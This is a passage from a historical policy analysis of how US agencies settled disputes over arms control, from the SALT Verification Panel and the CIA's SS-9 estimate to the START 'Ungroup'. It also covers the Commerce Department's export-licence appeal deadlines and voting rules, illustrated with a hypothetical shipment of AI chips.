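Actual meetings were less orderly than Lynn's plan. *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) is a second-hand account of the 29 September session. An official at the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites, wrote it from what an officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff had told him. In this account, Kissinger said he wanted to discuss general topics but then went through the summary report page by page. Elliot Richardson of the State Department was unhappy that nobody had defined a ban on multiple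 objects in space that would stop MIRV tests but still allow intelligence satellites. Paul Nitze asked how the United States could verify a limit on the weight a missile can carry, and nobody seems to have answered.

David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense and a founder of the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, disagreed with the CIA's Carl Duckett over a possible ban on suppressing telemetry. After Duckett explained how the ban would work, Packard, who thought he knew the subject, argued at length that it was infeasible and came close to belittling him. The group asked for a new definition. The panel existed to have technical arguments like this one. But Packard also raised an objection that more telemetry data could not have answered. When Kissinger asked why the United States should not want a ban on MIRV tests, Packard replied that it would stop the Americans but not the Soviets,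 because Congress would never pay for secret tests.

Gerard Smith also complained at the October meeting that the government was rushing and that the report was diffuse, and he said the president would need a recommendation from his main advisers. A set of building blocks can leave a president with many choices and no advice on which to make. Richardson wanted more in the report on which options were sensitive to cheating and how much the cheating would matter.

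The panel met nearly fifty times between 1969 and October 1972, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on SALT, and became the main forum for the technical side of the talks. Seventeen formal memoranda conveyed Nixon's decisions to the delegation over that period.

This analysis did not produce a ban on MIRVs. In 1970 the United States offered a ban with on-site inspections, which the Soviet government had long refused, and the Soviet counter-offer would have allowed flight tests to continue. American MIRVs entered service that year, and the Soviet Union later deployed its own. The U.S. Senate print *International Negotiation* argued that the Americans had treated SALT as a scientific problem while the Soviets treated it as a political one. The criticism is partly fair, because the panel could tell Nixon what a ban required, but he still had to decide how much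 to give up to get it.

### The SS-9 and the CIA's estimate

The panel's method assumed that intelligence agencies could report what they found. The White House and the Pentagon tested that assumption in a 1969 dispute over the SS-9, the largest Soviet intercontinental missile.

Nixon wanted Congress to pay for Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to protect American missile silos. His secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, argued that the Soviet Union had been testing its SS-9 missile with three independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) and could soon destroy most of America's Minuteman missiles in one strike. The CIA replied that the three warheads in the tests had no separate guidance and so could not hit dispersed targets. Its analysts also doubted that Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike. They thought this would cost too much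 and be nearly impossible militarily, and that the Soviets had to expect the Americans to match each step.

Laird could make the threat look larger by choosing a figure from within the range of the government's own projections. When the CIA reviewed the Pentagon's case for Safeguard, it noted that his forecast of about 400 large missiles by the mid-1970s came from the high end of that range (CIA's *Defense Department 'White Paper' on the Safeguard ABM System*).

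The government handled disagreements of this kind through the National Intelligence Estimate. A CIA office drafted the text, other agencies went over it word for word, and a board of intelligence chiefs approved it. Board members who disagreed could add a footnote. Estimates on Soviet forces usually appeared every year, and policymakers used them as the government's agreed account of the threat.

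Russell Jack Smith, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate at the time, describes what happened next in *Intelligence Production During The Helms Regime* (1995). In June 1969 a paper on the SS-9 reached the board after stormy meetings and came out full of dissenting footnotes. The next day the White House called in the CIA's deputy director to explain the agency's position. Kissinger then met the officials responsible and asked them to reorder the paper and give more evidence. They rewrote it but did not change their conclusions.

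The CIA came under pressure again over the annual estimate in September. Laird sent Richard Helms, the CIA director, written objections to a paragraph on the Soviet first-strike question. Separately, a Pentagon official told Helms that the paragraph contradicted Laird's public statements. Helms withdrew the paragraph on 4 September. The State Department's intelligence bureau put it back as a footnote in the bureau's own name.

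Helms had given way on the judgement about Soviet aims but not on the warheads. He later said that the CIA did not have a monopoly on wisdom and that he saw no great issue in the change. Russell Jack Smith thought Helms was protecting the agency's access to a president who already considered it biased. The two successive heads of the board that produced the estimates took the change more seriously. One of them, Abbot Smith, recalled that the deleted statement still appeared elsewhere in the document, but called the Nixon administration the first in which "intelligence was just another form of politics."

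In TIME, the journalist Ray Locker closely tied the pressure on the CIA to the fight over Safeguard. Part of that argument is hard to accept because the Senate narrowly approved the system in August 1969, before Helms removed the paragraph, and the estimate was secret. The more lasting harm was probably to the analysts, who learned that a cabinet member could get a finding struck out because it embarrassed him.

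The CIA turned out to be right about the missile. Helms reminded Kissinger in November 1970 that the Soviets had tested the three-warhead SS-9 seventeen times by that April, and the Soviets did not test a true MIRV until several years later. But an independent analysis can also be wrong. In 1970 newly obtained records showed that the number of weapons reaching South Vietnam through a Cambodian port was about twice the CIA's estimate and close to the military's. The CIA's analysts corrected their number at once, but the White House took the mistake as further evidence of bias.

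Kissinger responded to the SS-9 dispute by requiring later estimates on advanced Soviet weapons to set out all the data behind each judgement. This made the estimates long and very technical, and gave his own staff more power to draw conclusions, which Russell Jack Smith regretted. But it also made judgements easier for other agencies to check, because they could see the evidence. Footnotes also helped, because White House readers could see from them that the experts disagreed, even if they then ignored the dissenting views. In one estimate held by the Nixon Library, for example, the heads of the National Security Agency and of State and Air Force intelligence each recorded a separate view on the same paragraph.

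### Kissinger and Dobrynin

While the panel prepared positions for Gerard Smith's delegation, Kissinger was negotiating through a private back channel with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. According to the Office of the Historian, Nixon and Kissinger wanted to control SALT themselves and use it as leverage over the Soviet Union in other matters.

By early 1971 the formal talks had stalled because the Soviet side wanted to limit ABM systems first, while the Americans also wanted limits on offensive missiles. Kissinger and Dobrynin used the channel to work out a compromise under which the two governments would negotiate on both, and Nixon announced it on 20 May 1971. Kissinger went secretly to Moscow in April 1972 to prepare for a summit there, and on 26 May Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year agreement that froze much of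 each side's offensive missile force.

It also produced a damaging ambiguity. The delegation wanted an agreement to cover missiles on submarines as well as those on land, but in the private talks Kissinger indicated to Dobrynin that the United States could accept an agreement with or without submarine missiles. The Americans then had to win back what their delegation had been asking for all along. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44. Some of the difference arose because the Soviet Union was building submarines quickly and the United States was not, but critics in Congress found the unequal numbers easy to attack.

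Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, learned of Kissinger's private channel to the Soviet government only shortly before the May 1971 announcement. In his memoir, *Doubletalk* (1980), he objected that Kissinger had bargained over technical matters without the specialists who could have spotted a loose phrase, and had sometimes relied on Soviet interpreters. The Soviet government knew what both Kissinger and the American delegation were offering, while the delegation knew only its own offers. The delegation could therefore spend weeks defending a position that the White House had already softened.

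The documents support at least the complaint about communication. According to the Office of the Historian, the messages between Smith and Kissinger often show "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding". The volume's editor looked for ACDA papers to balance the White House's account, and the volume includes Smith's own records of telephone calls and meetings.

Kissinger had reasons for secrecy. Agencies that disliked a concession could leak it to Congress or the press, and a committee that needed everyone's consent might never have offered the compromise of May 1971. The Soviet leaders also wanted to deal with someone who clearly spoke for the president. But none of these reasons required him to keep the chief negotiator uninformed. A few trusted experts could have checked his wording, much as a small group with authority later did in the START talks on reducing nuclear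 arsenals.

Nixon and Kissinger nevertheless kept both systems after 1972. The Verification Panel still argued over American positions for a second agreement, SALT II, and Kissinger still met Dobrynin, according to another Office of the Historian volume.

### ACDA after SALT I

Critics of the 1972 agreements made ACDA one of their targets, though Kissinger had settled many of the disputed terms himself. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured large defence budgets, thought the negotiators had conceded too much. Smith left at the start of 1973. The administration cut the agency's budget and staff, replaced many of its senior officials and gave leadership of the SALT delegation to somebody else. Nixon also let Jackson pick the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, General Edward Rowny, which the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office describes as an unusual privilege.

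The 1961 Act gave the director access to the president, but it did not prevent any of this. A president who wanted to please the agency's opponents could appoint a more sceptical director and request less money for the agency. He could also leave the director out of the most important negotiations without breaking the Act, as had already happened with the back channel.

The agency lasted another quarter of a century. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), it played an important part in most, if not all, nuclear agreements after 1961, and in treaties on biological, chemical and conventional weapons. Its director was still the principal adviser to the president, the national security adviser and the secretary of state on arms control in 1998, according to that year's U.S. Government Manual. Congress then passed a law that merged ACDA into the State Department on 1 April 1999. References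 to the ACDA director in older laws now mean the secretary of state, under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 6521*.

Supporters of a separate agency argue that someone must press for arms control even when it is inconvenient. A secretary of state may give up a verification rule to improve relations with Moscow, and a secretary of defense may want to keep a weapon that a treaty would ban. An agency devoted to arms control has no such competing aims. Its specialists also stay long enough to remember how an earlier treaty went wrong. The argument resembles Alexander George's case for multiple advocacy.

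The case against a separate agency starts with its single-mindedness. Other agencies could discount ACDA's analysis because they assumed it always wanted an agreement, just as they discounted the Air Force's figures on the need for bombers. An agency that is not responsible for the drawbacks of its advice can ask for too much. Opponents also thought a separate agency duplicated work that the State Department could do, especially after the Cold War ended. An agency of 250 people will struggle to win an argument with the Pentagon unless the president wants it to.

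A merger avoids some of that friction, but it can also keep disputes from reaching the president. If ACDA's director and the secretary of state disagreed over a treaty, the director had a statutory basis for giving the president his own advice. After 1999 the official in charge of arms control reported to the secretary, who could settle the disagreement within the department.

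## Nuclear arms control, 1981–1991: deadlock and a small group with authority

For much of the 1980s the State and Defense departments could not agree on which nuclear weapons the United States should offer to give up, but by 1991 much the same agencies could agree on large cuts within weeks. They argued over two main sets of talks with the Soviet Union. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which followed SALT, covered long-range missiles and bombers. The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) covered missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic.

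### Burt and Perle

Ronald Reagan filled many posts with critics of earlier arms control. By November 1981 his administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish group that had opposed President Carter's negotiations, according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. One was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. Perle's main opponent was Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's politico-military bureau and later its European bureau. Rovit compared what the two men had argued before and after they took office, and found that critics who had wanted arms control to do less were now writing unusually ambitious proposals.

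Perle and Burt first fought over the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads. NATO planned to answer it with 572 American missiles in Western Europe, a mix of Pershing II ballistic missiles and slower Tomahawk cruise missiles. Under a proposal called the zero option, NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union removed the SS-20s aimed at Europe. Time reported that Perle extended the demand to SS-20s in Asia because they could be moved. Burt and the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted a smaller trade in which the Soviet Union would keep some SS-20s and NATO would deploy enough missiles to match their warheads. Perle won after months of argument, and Reagan announced the zero option in November 1981.

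The best-known account of these disputes is *Deadly Gambits* (1984) by Strobe Talbott, Time's diplomatic correspondent. Talbott describes a president who had little interest in the subject and left the contest to two assistant secretaries, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book. The zero option was ambiguous enough to keep officials fighting for many more months, as Peace Magazine, a disarmament movement publication, noted in its review.

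Talbott's book reflects his point of view. The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Shadow* (1984) admired the book but found it slanted against the administration and lacking detail on the Soviet side. Claremont Review of Books' *Deadly Habits*, a conservative review, accepted that the administration had two camps but criticized how Talbott treated them.

Former officials recalled the contest in much the same way at a 2000 roundtable, published in *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler 2001). Admiral Jonathan Howe, who took over the politico-military bureau from Burt, remembered many committee meetings as a battle between "the two Richards". He added that the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff often held similar views, while the civilians around the secretary of defense disagreed with both. The dispute was therefore not simply between diplomats and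 soldiers, and it mattered a good deal whom the president had appointed, as Krasner had argued in 1972.

The same camps shaped the first American position for START. Perle's office wanted to limit throw-weight, the load a missile can lift, because Soviet missiles were much larger. The State Department preferred to limit the number of missiles and warheads, which the Soviet government was more likely to discuss. The first phase of Reagan's May 1982 proposal would cut ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000 on each side, and the second would deal with throw-weight. The agencies could all support this because it put off deciding what the United States would accept if it could not have both.

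### The walk in the woods

Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation to the INF talks, had also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, but he wanted an agreement and doubted the zero option would produce one. On 16 July 1982 he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the woods outside Geneva and worked out a compromise that neither government had authorised.

Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. An American launcher would carry four cruise missiles with one warhead each, and a Soviet launcher would carry one SS-20 with three warheads. That gave

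75 × 4 = 300 American warheads and 75 × 3 = 225 Soviet warheads.

In return for the larger number, the United States would give up the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets in minutes, while a cruise missile took hours. The Soviet Union would also freeze its SS-20s in Asia at 90.

Howe said the bureaucracy had known nothing about the formula. Nitze brought it home and then helped officials work out whether it made sense. Perle fought it. Reagan disliked giving up a fast missile while the Soviet Union kept its own, and he turned the terms down in September. The Soviet government also rejected them, so the formula would have failed even if every agency in Washington had liked it.

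Nitze's bargain resembled Kissinger's private deals with Dobrynin in 1971 and 1972 in that the specialists saw the terms late. But Kissinger had President Nixon's backing, while Nitze was offering his own president an idea that an influential part of the Pentagon opposed. The bargain also hurt Nitze's reputation afterwards. Allen Holmes, who ran the politico-military bureau from 1985, remembered colleagues warning one another that Nitze gave things away and took walks in the woods. The Soviet delegation left the INF talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe.

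### Why nobody below the president could decide

The Heritage Foundation argued in 1989 that no department had clear authority over arms control policy and that internal battles were likely unless the president put somebody in charge. The foundation was a conservative critic of the State Department, but Holmes's memories support it on this point. He chaired most of the committees of assistant secretaries, but on START he shared the chair with Perle, so two officials of equal rank who disagreed about the treaty were also supposed to mediate the dispute.

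Perle was often abroad, and nobody from his office could bargain while he was away because he left strict instructions, which one of his deputies made stricter. Holmes once followed him into the men's room at the British Embassy with text that Perle's staff had said he would never accept. Perle read it and said it was fine. At least on that text, the committee had been stuck because Perle's staff had no authority to agree to it.

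When disputes went up a level, the officials there were split in the same way. George Shultz, who replaced Haig in 1982, wanted to negotiate. According to Holmes, the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, and the CIA director, William Casey, were absolutely opposed. Shultz could see Reagan alone but did not want to do it too often. In Reagan's second term, the secretaries of state and defense met every Wednesday for breakfast with their deputies and the national security adviser, and went through seven to fourteen disputes that their departments had failed to settle. The adviser took any that remained unsettled to the president.

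Reagan did not always choose between competing positions. Peter Rodman, who worked on his National Security Council staff, said in another roundtable, *The Bush Administration National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2000), that Reagan imposed his will on matters he cared about but at other times compromised or put the decision off. Rodman was thinking mainly of disputes over the use of military force, but Reagan did something similar in arms control in October 1985. Officials disagreed over whether the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to test new kinds of missile defence in space. Perle and his allies said it did, while Shultz wanted the programme to stay within the older, narrower reading. Reagan decided that the broad reading was legally correct but that the programme would follow the narrow one. Both camps could claim a success, and the Soviet government still did not know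 what the United States would do.

Reagan's refusal to choose mattered more because no one else, including the National Security Council's staff, could choose for him. Howe called the staff facilitators, and Reagan had six national security advisers in eight years.

The process improved in Reagan's second term. From late 1984 Nitze advised Shultz directly, and Shultz later wrote that committees would keep meeting while decisions came from the "Nitze–Shultz–Reagan lineup", a phrase quoted in *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of a Nitze biography. Frank Carlucci became national security adviser after the Iran-Contra affair. He brought Weinberger and Shultz before Reagan, asked each for his view, added his own and asked for a decision, and Reagan tended to say that Carlucci's answer sounded about right.

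At a lower level, Colonel Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff started an informal Arms Control Support Group around 1986. It brought together officials at roughly the assistant secretary level from State, Defense, the Joint Chiefs and the CIA. Susan Koch, who worked on arms control for three agencies in these years, credited the group with some of the hard decisions behind the INF treaty of 1987 and the first START treaty.

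### The Ungroup

When George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989, Arnold Kanter took over the council staff's office for defence policy and arms control, under the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft. At first Kanter chaired the official committee on the subject, whose meetings Koch remembered as very large and unwieldy. He soon gave them up for a smaller group. It did not exist officially, so its members called it the Ungroup.

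According to Koch, the group had six members, including Kanter, its chair. Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary, represented the State Department, and Stephen Hadley, an assistant secretary, represented Defense. The Joint Chiefs sent the general who served as assistant to their chairman. Douglas MacEachin represented the intelligence agencies, and Ronald Lehman represented ACDA, which he directed. When Kanter moved to the State Department in 1991, his deputy, John Gordon, replaced him as chair. Besides START, the group worked on chemical weapons, conventional forces in Europe and Open Skies, a treaty that lets countries fly over one another's military sites.

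The unofficial group had no charter, and its members had no written power to commit their departments, so they relied on personal authority. Kanter said Hadley's role was much larger than his rank or job description suggested. Dennis Ross, one of Secretary of State James Baker's closest aides, said that anyone who wanted to get something done at Defense worked with Hadley. Unlike Perle's staff, Hadley could give an agreement that other agencies treated as the Pentagon's, because they expected Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, to stand by it.

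If the six could not agree, they could take the question directly to Scowcroft, Baker, Cheney and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs from October 1989. These four met regularly in Scowcroft's office to settle arms control questions, with one deputy each, and Scowcroft then told Bush the result. Bush wanted to be in the room for most other subjects, but Ross said Bush had no interest in the details of arms control agreements. Baker's staff also had orders to avoid quarrels. Everyone knew that Baker would go to Bush if he had to, and that Scowcroft preferred to settle disputes before that happened.

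Kanter said the process was regular and predictable, with known participants and proper analysis, and not a casual arrangement among friends. In his account, it differed from the official process mainly because the president's directive did not set it out. The papers answered specific questions. He said the people who wrote them were trying to find the right answer and had not started from a position they had to defend.

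The group was also close to the negotiators. The delegation in Geneva worked from instructions agreed in Washington, and Bush chose Burt to lead it in 1989. Linton Brooks led it in the final stage, according to PIR Center's *Interview with Ambassador Linton Brooks within «Oral History of Nuclear Nonproliferation» Project* (2023). Lehman had led the START team under Reagan. Members of the Ungroup accompanied Baker as staff when he met the Soviet foreign minister, so the people who had written the American position were there when it had to change. Gerard Smith had no such link to Kissinger's talks.

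All this praise comes from people with a reason to give it. Koch worked for two of the group's members. At the start of the other roundtable, Daalder told speakers they could later remove anything they regretted saying. Edward Rowny, who had led Reagan's first START delegation, remembered the period less fondly. He recalled in *Engineer Memoirs* that he stayed on as an adviser until 1990, when he resigned, unhappy with how the Bush administration was using him. Rowny had his own bias, since he told the Miller Center that he had left the army in 1979 in protest at SALT II. But his departure suggests that a team may get on well partly because those who disagree have left.

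### Mobile missiles in START

A long-range missile on a truck or train is hard to find, so an enemy gains less by striking first. It is also hard to count, which makes a treaty that limits numbers difficult to verify. In 1983 a commission chaired by Scowcroft recommended a small, single-warhead missile that could be mobile, and the Air Force began to develop one. Two years later Reagan's negotiators proposed to ban all mobile long-range missiles, mainly because they were hard to count. The ban would have covered the mobile missile that the United States was developing. The Soviet Union, which was already deploying mobile missiles, refused to give them up.

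Some of this dispute was about facts, such as whether inspectors could keep track of the missiles. The rest was about which missiles the Pentagon should buy, and whether protecting missiles by hiding them was worth being less certain how many the Soviets had.

Bush dealt with the purchases first, deciding in April 1989 to ask Congress for both the small missile and a rail-based version of a larger one. That September, at a meeting in Wyoming, Baker told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that the United States would drop its proposed ban if Congress paid for the American missiles. The two governments could then negotiate a limit and how to check it.

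Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the first START treaty on 31 July 1991. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, of which no more than 1,100 could be on mobile missiles. Every mobile missile carried a unique identifying mark. Road-mobile launchers had to stay in small areas around their bases except for exercises and similar movements, and foreign inspectors permanently monitored the gates of certain missile plants. These rules made a large hidden force much harder to build, though they did not make mobile missiles easy to count. Two months after the signing, Bush cancelled both American mobile programmes.

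A group like Kanter's was well suited to rules of this kind, which needed intelligence officers, lawyers and generals to look at the same text, but it could not have decided which missiles the country would buy. Scowcroft, who oversaw the process, was not neutral, because he had recommended one of those missiles himself. Richard Haass, who also worked on Bush's council staff, thought an adviser could hold views of his own if he reported everyone else's fairly and gave his separately.

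### What made the difference

*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) says historians still generally see START as a significant advance because it was the first agreement to make major cuts in both warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them. Moscow deserves much of the credit. In the INF treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all its intermediate-range missiles, including those in Asia, as Perle had asked in 1981. The American committees had improved somewhat by then, but the Soviet position had changed more.

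Soviet concessions could also let American agencies avoid settling a dispute. For years the Soviet government had said it would not sign START without an agreement on missile defences, and American officials had never settled what they wanted the ABM Treaty to mean. Shevardnadze dropped the condition at the Wyoming meeting, so the United States could finish START without resolving that dispute.

A concession can also start an argument, because an agency can easily support a demand that it expects the other side to refuse. In the talks on chemical weapons, the United States had proposed inspections at very short notice anywhere in the Soviet Union. When Soviet negotiators accepted, Holmes did not believe them. Shultz asked whether inspectors could really look for a laboratory in the Kremlin, and was told that they could. According to Daalder and Elisa Harris, a former council official, inspections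 at any time and in any place had been Perle's idea, and Perle then vetoed them.

The president's wish for a treaty only partly explains whether officials could agree on one. According to Holmes, Reagan wanted to eliminate all offensive nuclear weapons, and Shultz had to remind him that the country would need to keep a few. But officials could not use that goal to choose between throw-weight and warheads. Bush cared less about the details, but he had four senior people who could settle them, and he would accept their decisions.

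Those four, and the officials under them, also thought more alike. David Gompert, who served on Bush's council staff, said ideology had divided several administrations he had worked in, especially on arms control, but that these divisions had largely disappeared under Bush. This is probably a large part of the explanation. Bush's officials shared a willingness to settle disagreements and stop arguing afterwards. They did not all need to start from the same beliefs about the Soviet Union, since Perle and Nitze had belonged to the same committee of hawks and still fought each other.

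The best evidence for the group's design comes from the Bush administration, where Kanter chaired both the official committee and the Ungroup, under the same president and with the same agencies. The large committee was unwieldy, while the small group produced agreed positions. Philip Zelikow, who had also served on the council's staff but had left the government by September 1991, was struck by how quickly Kanter's group worked that month, when Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Koch, however, understood that the idea came mainly from a small circle in the Defense Department. Even if she is right, the habit of working in small groups helped.

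The small-group approach did not work everywhere. Bush's officials tried it in world trade negotiations, where the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Agriculture Department and the trade representative all had a stake and each had allies in Congress or industry. Ross described relations with the Treasury as combat. Frontier AI looks more like the trade negotiations than like START, because several of the agencies involved have companies to answer to, and six people could not easily speak for all of them. On Yugoslavia, which broke apart in 1991, nearly the same team that had handled arms control met constantly and achieved little. Gompert blamed a loss of trust between civilians and the military, while Kanter thought the process had worked and that senior officials did not want to intervene.

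The Clinton administration later deliberately copied the design when it sought to add inspections or similar checks to the treaty that bans biological weapons. Almost every agency had opposed the policy when Clinton adopted it in 1993, and the Commerce Department and the biotechnology industry now had a say as well. Harris helped set up a small senior group, modeled on Linhard's and Kanter's, to get past the resistance. She told the roundtable in 2000 that the agencies were still resisting and many of their leaders were indifferent, despite the president's support.

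## Written rules for disputes: deadlines, votes and appeals

Kanter's Ungroup depended on six people who trusted one another and could speak for their departments. Governments can't count on having such people, so for some recurring disputes they write down in advance who votes, how long each agency has, and who hears an appeal. The United States has had such rules for export licences since the 1990s.

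American companies need a licence to export many dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These goods include advanced AI chips, and export controls have since extended to frontier models, including Anthropic's. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences, but the departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. President Clinton's Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Federal Register, 1995), sets out how these agencies should settle disagreements.

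### Ninety days to the president

The current regulation, BIS's *Part 750*, keeps the order's time limits. They run in calendar days from the day BIS registers a complete application.

| Step | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
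| A department appeals | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department appeals again | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to ninety days, by which time the government must have settled the application or sent it to the president, who has no deadline.

A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If a department sends no recommendation within thirty days, or recommends denial without giving reasons, BIS treats it as having no objection. This makes it hard for an agency to block a sale by failing to reply. The National Security Council's rules do little to prevent agencies from blocking decisions this way.

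The Operating Committee takes every case on which the reviewing departments disagree. The secretary of commerce appoints its chair, who normally decides alone after considering the departments' recommendations and anything the applicant says in person at an open session.

The two bodies above it decide by majority vote. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy consists of assistant secretaries from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Export Administration Review Board consists of the secretaries of those four departments. Commerce chairs both. Military and intelligence representatives attend without a vote.

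A department's first appeal must be signed by an official whose post requires Senate confirmation, or by someone properly acting in that post. The head of the department must sign any later ones. If no department appeals in time, the latest decision is final. A Pentagon licensing officer who loses at the Operating Committee therefore has five days to persuade a political appointee to appeal.

The process can take much longer than ninety calendar days, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while American officials check a foreign buyer, and while a foreign government prepares a promise about how the goods will be used. It also stops for consultations that international agreements require and for certain notices to Congress. Some of these pauses have limits. For example, officials must request a check on a buyer within five days of deciding they need one, and must finish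 analysing the result within five days.

### A disputed shipment of AI chips

Suppose a company applies to ship 10,000 AI chips to a data-centre operator abroad. Commerce wants to approve the sale. Energy, which is mainly concerned with nuclear uses, has no objection. Defense thinks a hostile military could rent the computing power, and State thinks the operator might resell the chips.

By day 9, BIS has sent the application and its own analysis to the other three departments. They have ten days to say what information is missing, and on day 19 Defense asks for a list of the operator's customers. The day count pauses until the company supplies the list. By day 39, Energy has recommended approval, while Defense and State have recommended denial.

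The Operating Committee's chair hears the arguments and approves the licence on day 53, perhaps on the condition that the operator report its large customers. Defense appeals on day 58. The Advisory Committee votes on day 69 and ties two to two.

Neither the order nor the current licensing regulation has a rule for a tie. Commerce could argue that the chair's approval stands because no majority has overturned it. But the chair's decision becomes final only if no department appeals in time, and Defense did appeal. Defense would also have difficulty appealing further, because only a department that dissents from a majority decision may appeal to the Review Board, and there was no majority.

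The more natural reading is that the case keeps moving up, because every application must be settled or go to the president by day 90. The secretary of commerce can also call a meeting of the Review Board without waiting for an appeal. If the four secretaries split in the same way on day 85, the president would have the case by day 90. The company could not ship the chips before the president decided, so the tie would help Defense and State until then.

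The Clinton administration's *Further Amendment to Executive Order 12981, as Amended* (1999) made ties more likely by abolishing the fifth vote, which had belonged to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, when that agency merged into the State Department. With five members voting, one side always had a majority. BIS's regulation still lists the agency as a reviewer more than 25 years after it closed, and its drafters did not add a rule for an even number of votes.

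Some cases go to a majority vote of the Operating Committee instead of being decided by its chair alone. An October 1996 order, *Amendment to Executive Order 12981* (1996), introduced these votes for certain commercial communications satellites and for technology used in the hottest parts of aircraft engines. Both had moved from the State Department's list of military goods to the Commerce Department's list. In 2018 Congress added a provision, now in the U.S. Code, that the committee "may" also decide by majority vote on "emerging or foundational technology".

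That category would matter a good deal to the chip company. If the committee voted on its application, the two-to-two split would come on day 53, and Commerce would have no approval to defend on appeal. But a chip does not belong to the category just because it is new. Agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies through a separate process, and BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* says only that research from that process helped develop the October 2022 controls on advanced chips for China.

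A report from a House of Representatives committee wanted the Operating Committee to use majority voting more generally, especially for exports to China. *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a summary of the report, says the committee also wanted licensing officers to act less like the "voice of business" and deny more licences. Majority voting would help with that. At present Commerce can prevail at the first stage against all three other departments, which must then find a senior official willing to appeal. Under majority voting, Commerce would need the support of at least two of them. There would also be more ties at the first stage, so senior officials would have more cases to settle.

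### Which side each default favours

Licensing rules favour Commerce at the start, because its appointee makes the decision and another department's silence counts as consent. Delay favours the departments that object, because the goods cannot be exported until BIS issues a licence. But in the invented case, delay helps whoever wants the model released, and a ninety-day procedure would end long after the release.

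BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign companies and other parties that generally cannot receive American goods covered by the export regulations unless the seller gets a licence. The End-User Review Committee, made up of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, decides who goes on it. Any member can propose a change. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, adding a party takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

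With four members voting, three can therefore put a chip maker on the list, and any one of them can block its removal. There is a reasonable case for favouring restriction in this way, because sensitive equipment is hard to recover once a company has received it, and a company listed by mistake can ask for a review. However, that company can lose most of its American suppliers while it waits. A rule printed in the Federal Register (2008) made the right to request removal explicit.

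A member's veto over removing a company from the list can be overturned on appeal. Any member that dislikes the result can take it to the Advisory Committee and then to the Review Board, where a majority is enough even to remove a company. If Energy alone wanted to keep a company on the list, the other three members could appeal and outvote it. The veto would still give Energy some time and a hearing before more senior officials.

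The committee must vote within thirty days of the chair circulating a proposal, unless every member agrees to postpone. If a majority vote does not produce a decision by the deadline, a case the licensing regulation does not cover, the matter goes to the assistant secretaries. After a two-to-two vote on adding a firm, for example, the firm would stay off the list and could keep buying whatever the existing rules allowed until the assistant secretaries decided.

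BIS has different voting rules for its Validated End-User programme, which lets approved foreign companies receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote for approval but only a majority for removal. These thresholds are the reverse of those for the Entity List, but in both cases tightening controls takes fewer votes than loosening them.

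The Vulnerabilities Equities Process has written rules for disputes like the one between the two cyber agencies in the invented case. The US government uses it to decide whether to tell a software maker about a previously unknown flaw or keep the flaw secret so that American agencies can exploit it. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of such a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency. Agencies with a stake in the matter say what they want and try to agree. If they fail, an interagency board can decide by majority vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council's committees.

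The charter favours disclosing a flaw unless the government has an overriding reason to keep it secret. But the flaw stays secret while officials argue, so delay helps the agencies that want to keep it secret. Disclosure is also hard to reverse, while the government can review a decision to keep a flaw secret and disclose it later.

A deadline would help only with flaws that enter the process. If the hypothetical developer found 400 flaws itself, it could report them to the software makers without asking the government board. The board would have a role if the developer gave the flaws to an agency first, or if the signals agency had already found some of them. A batch of 400 would also be hard to handle for officials who normally weigh one flaw at a time.

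### How many cases go up

BIS's 2023 report has official figures on escalation. In the year to September 2023, BIS processed 37,943 licence applications. The Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 of those went on to the Advisory Committee. The ratios are roughly

614 / 37,943 = 1.6 per cent and 45 / 614 = 7.3 per cent.

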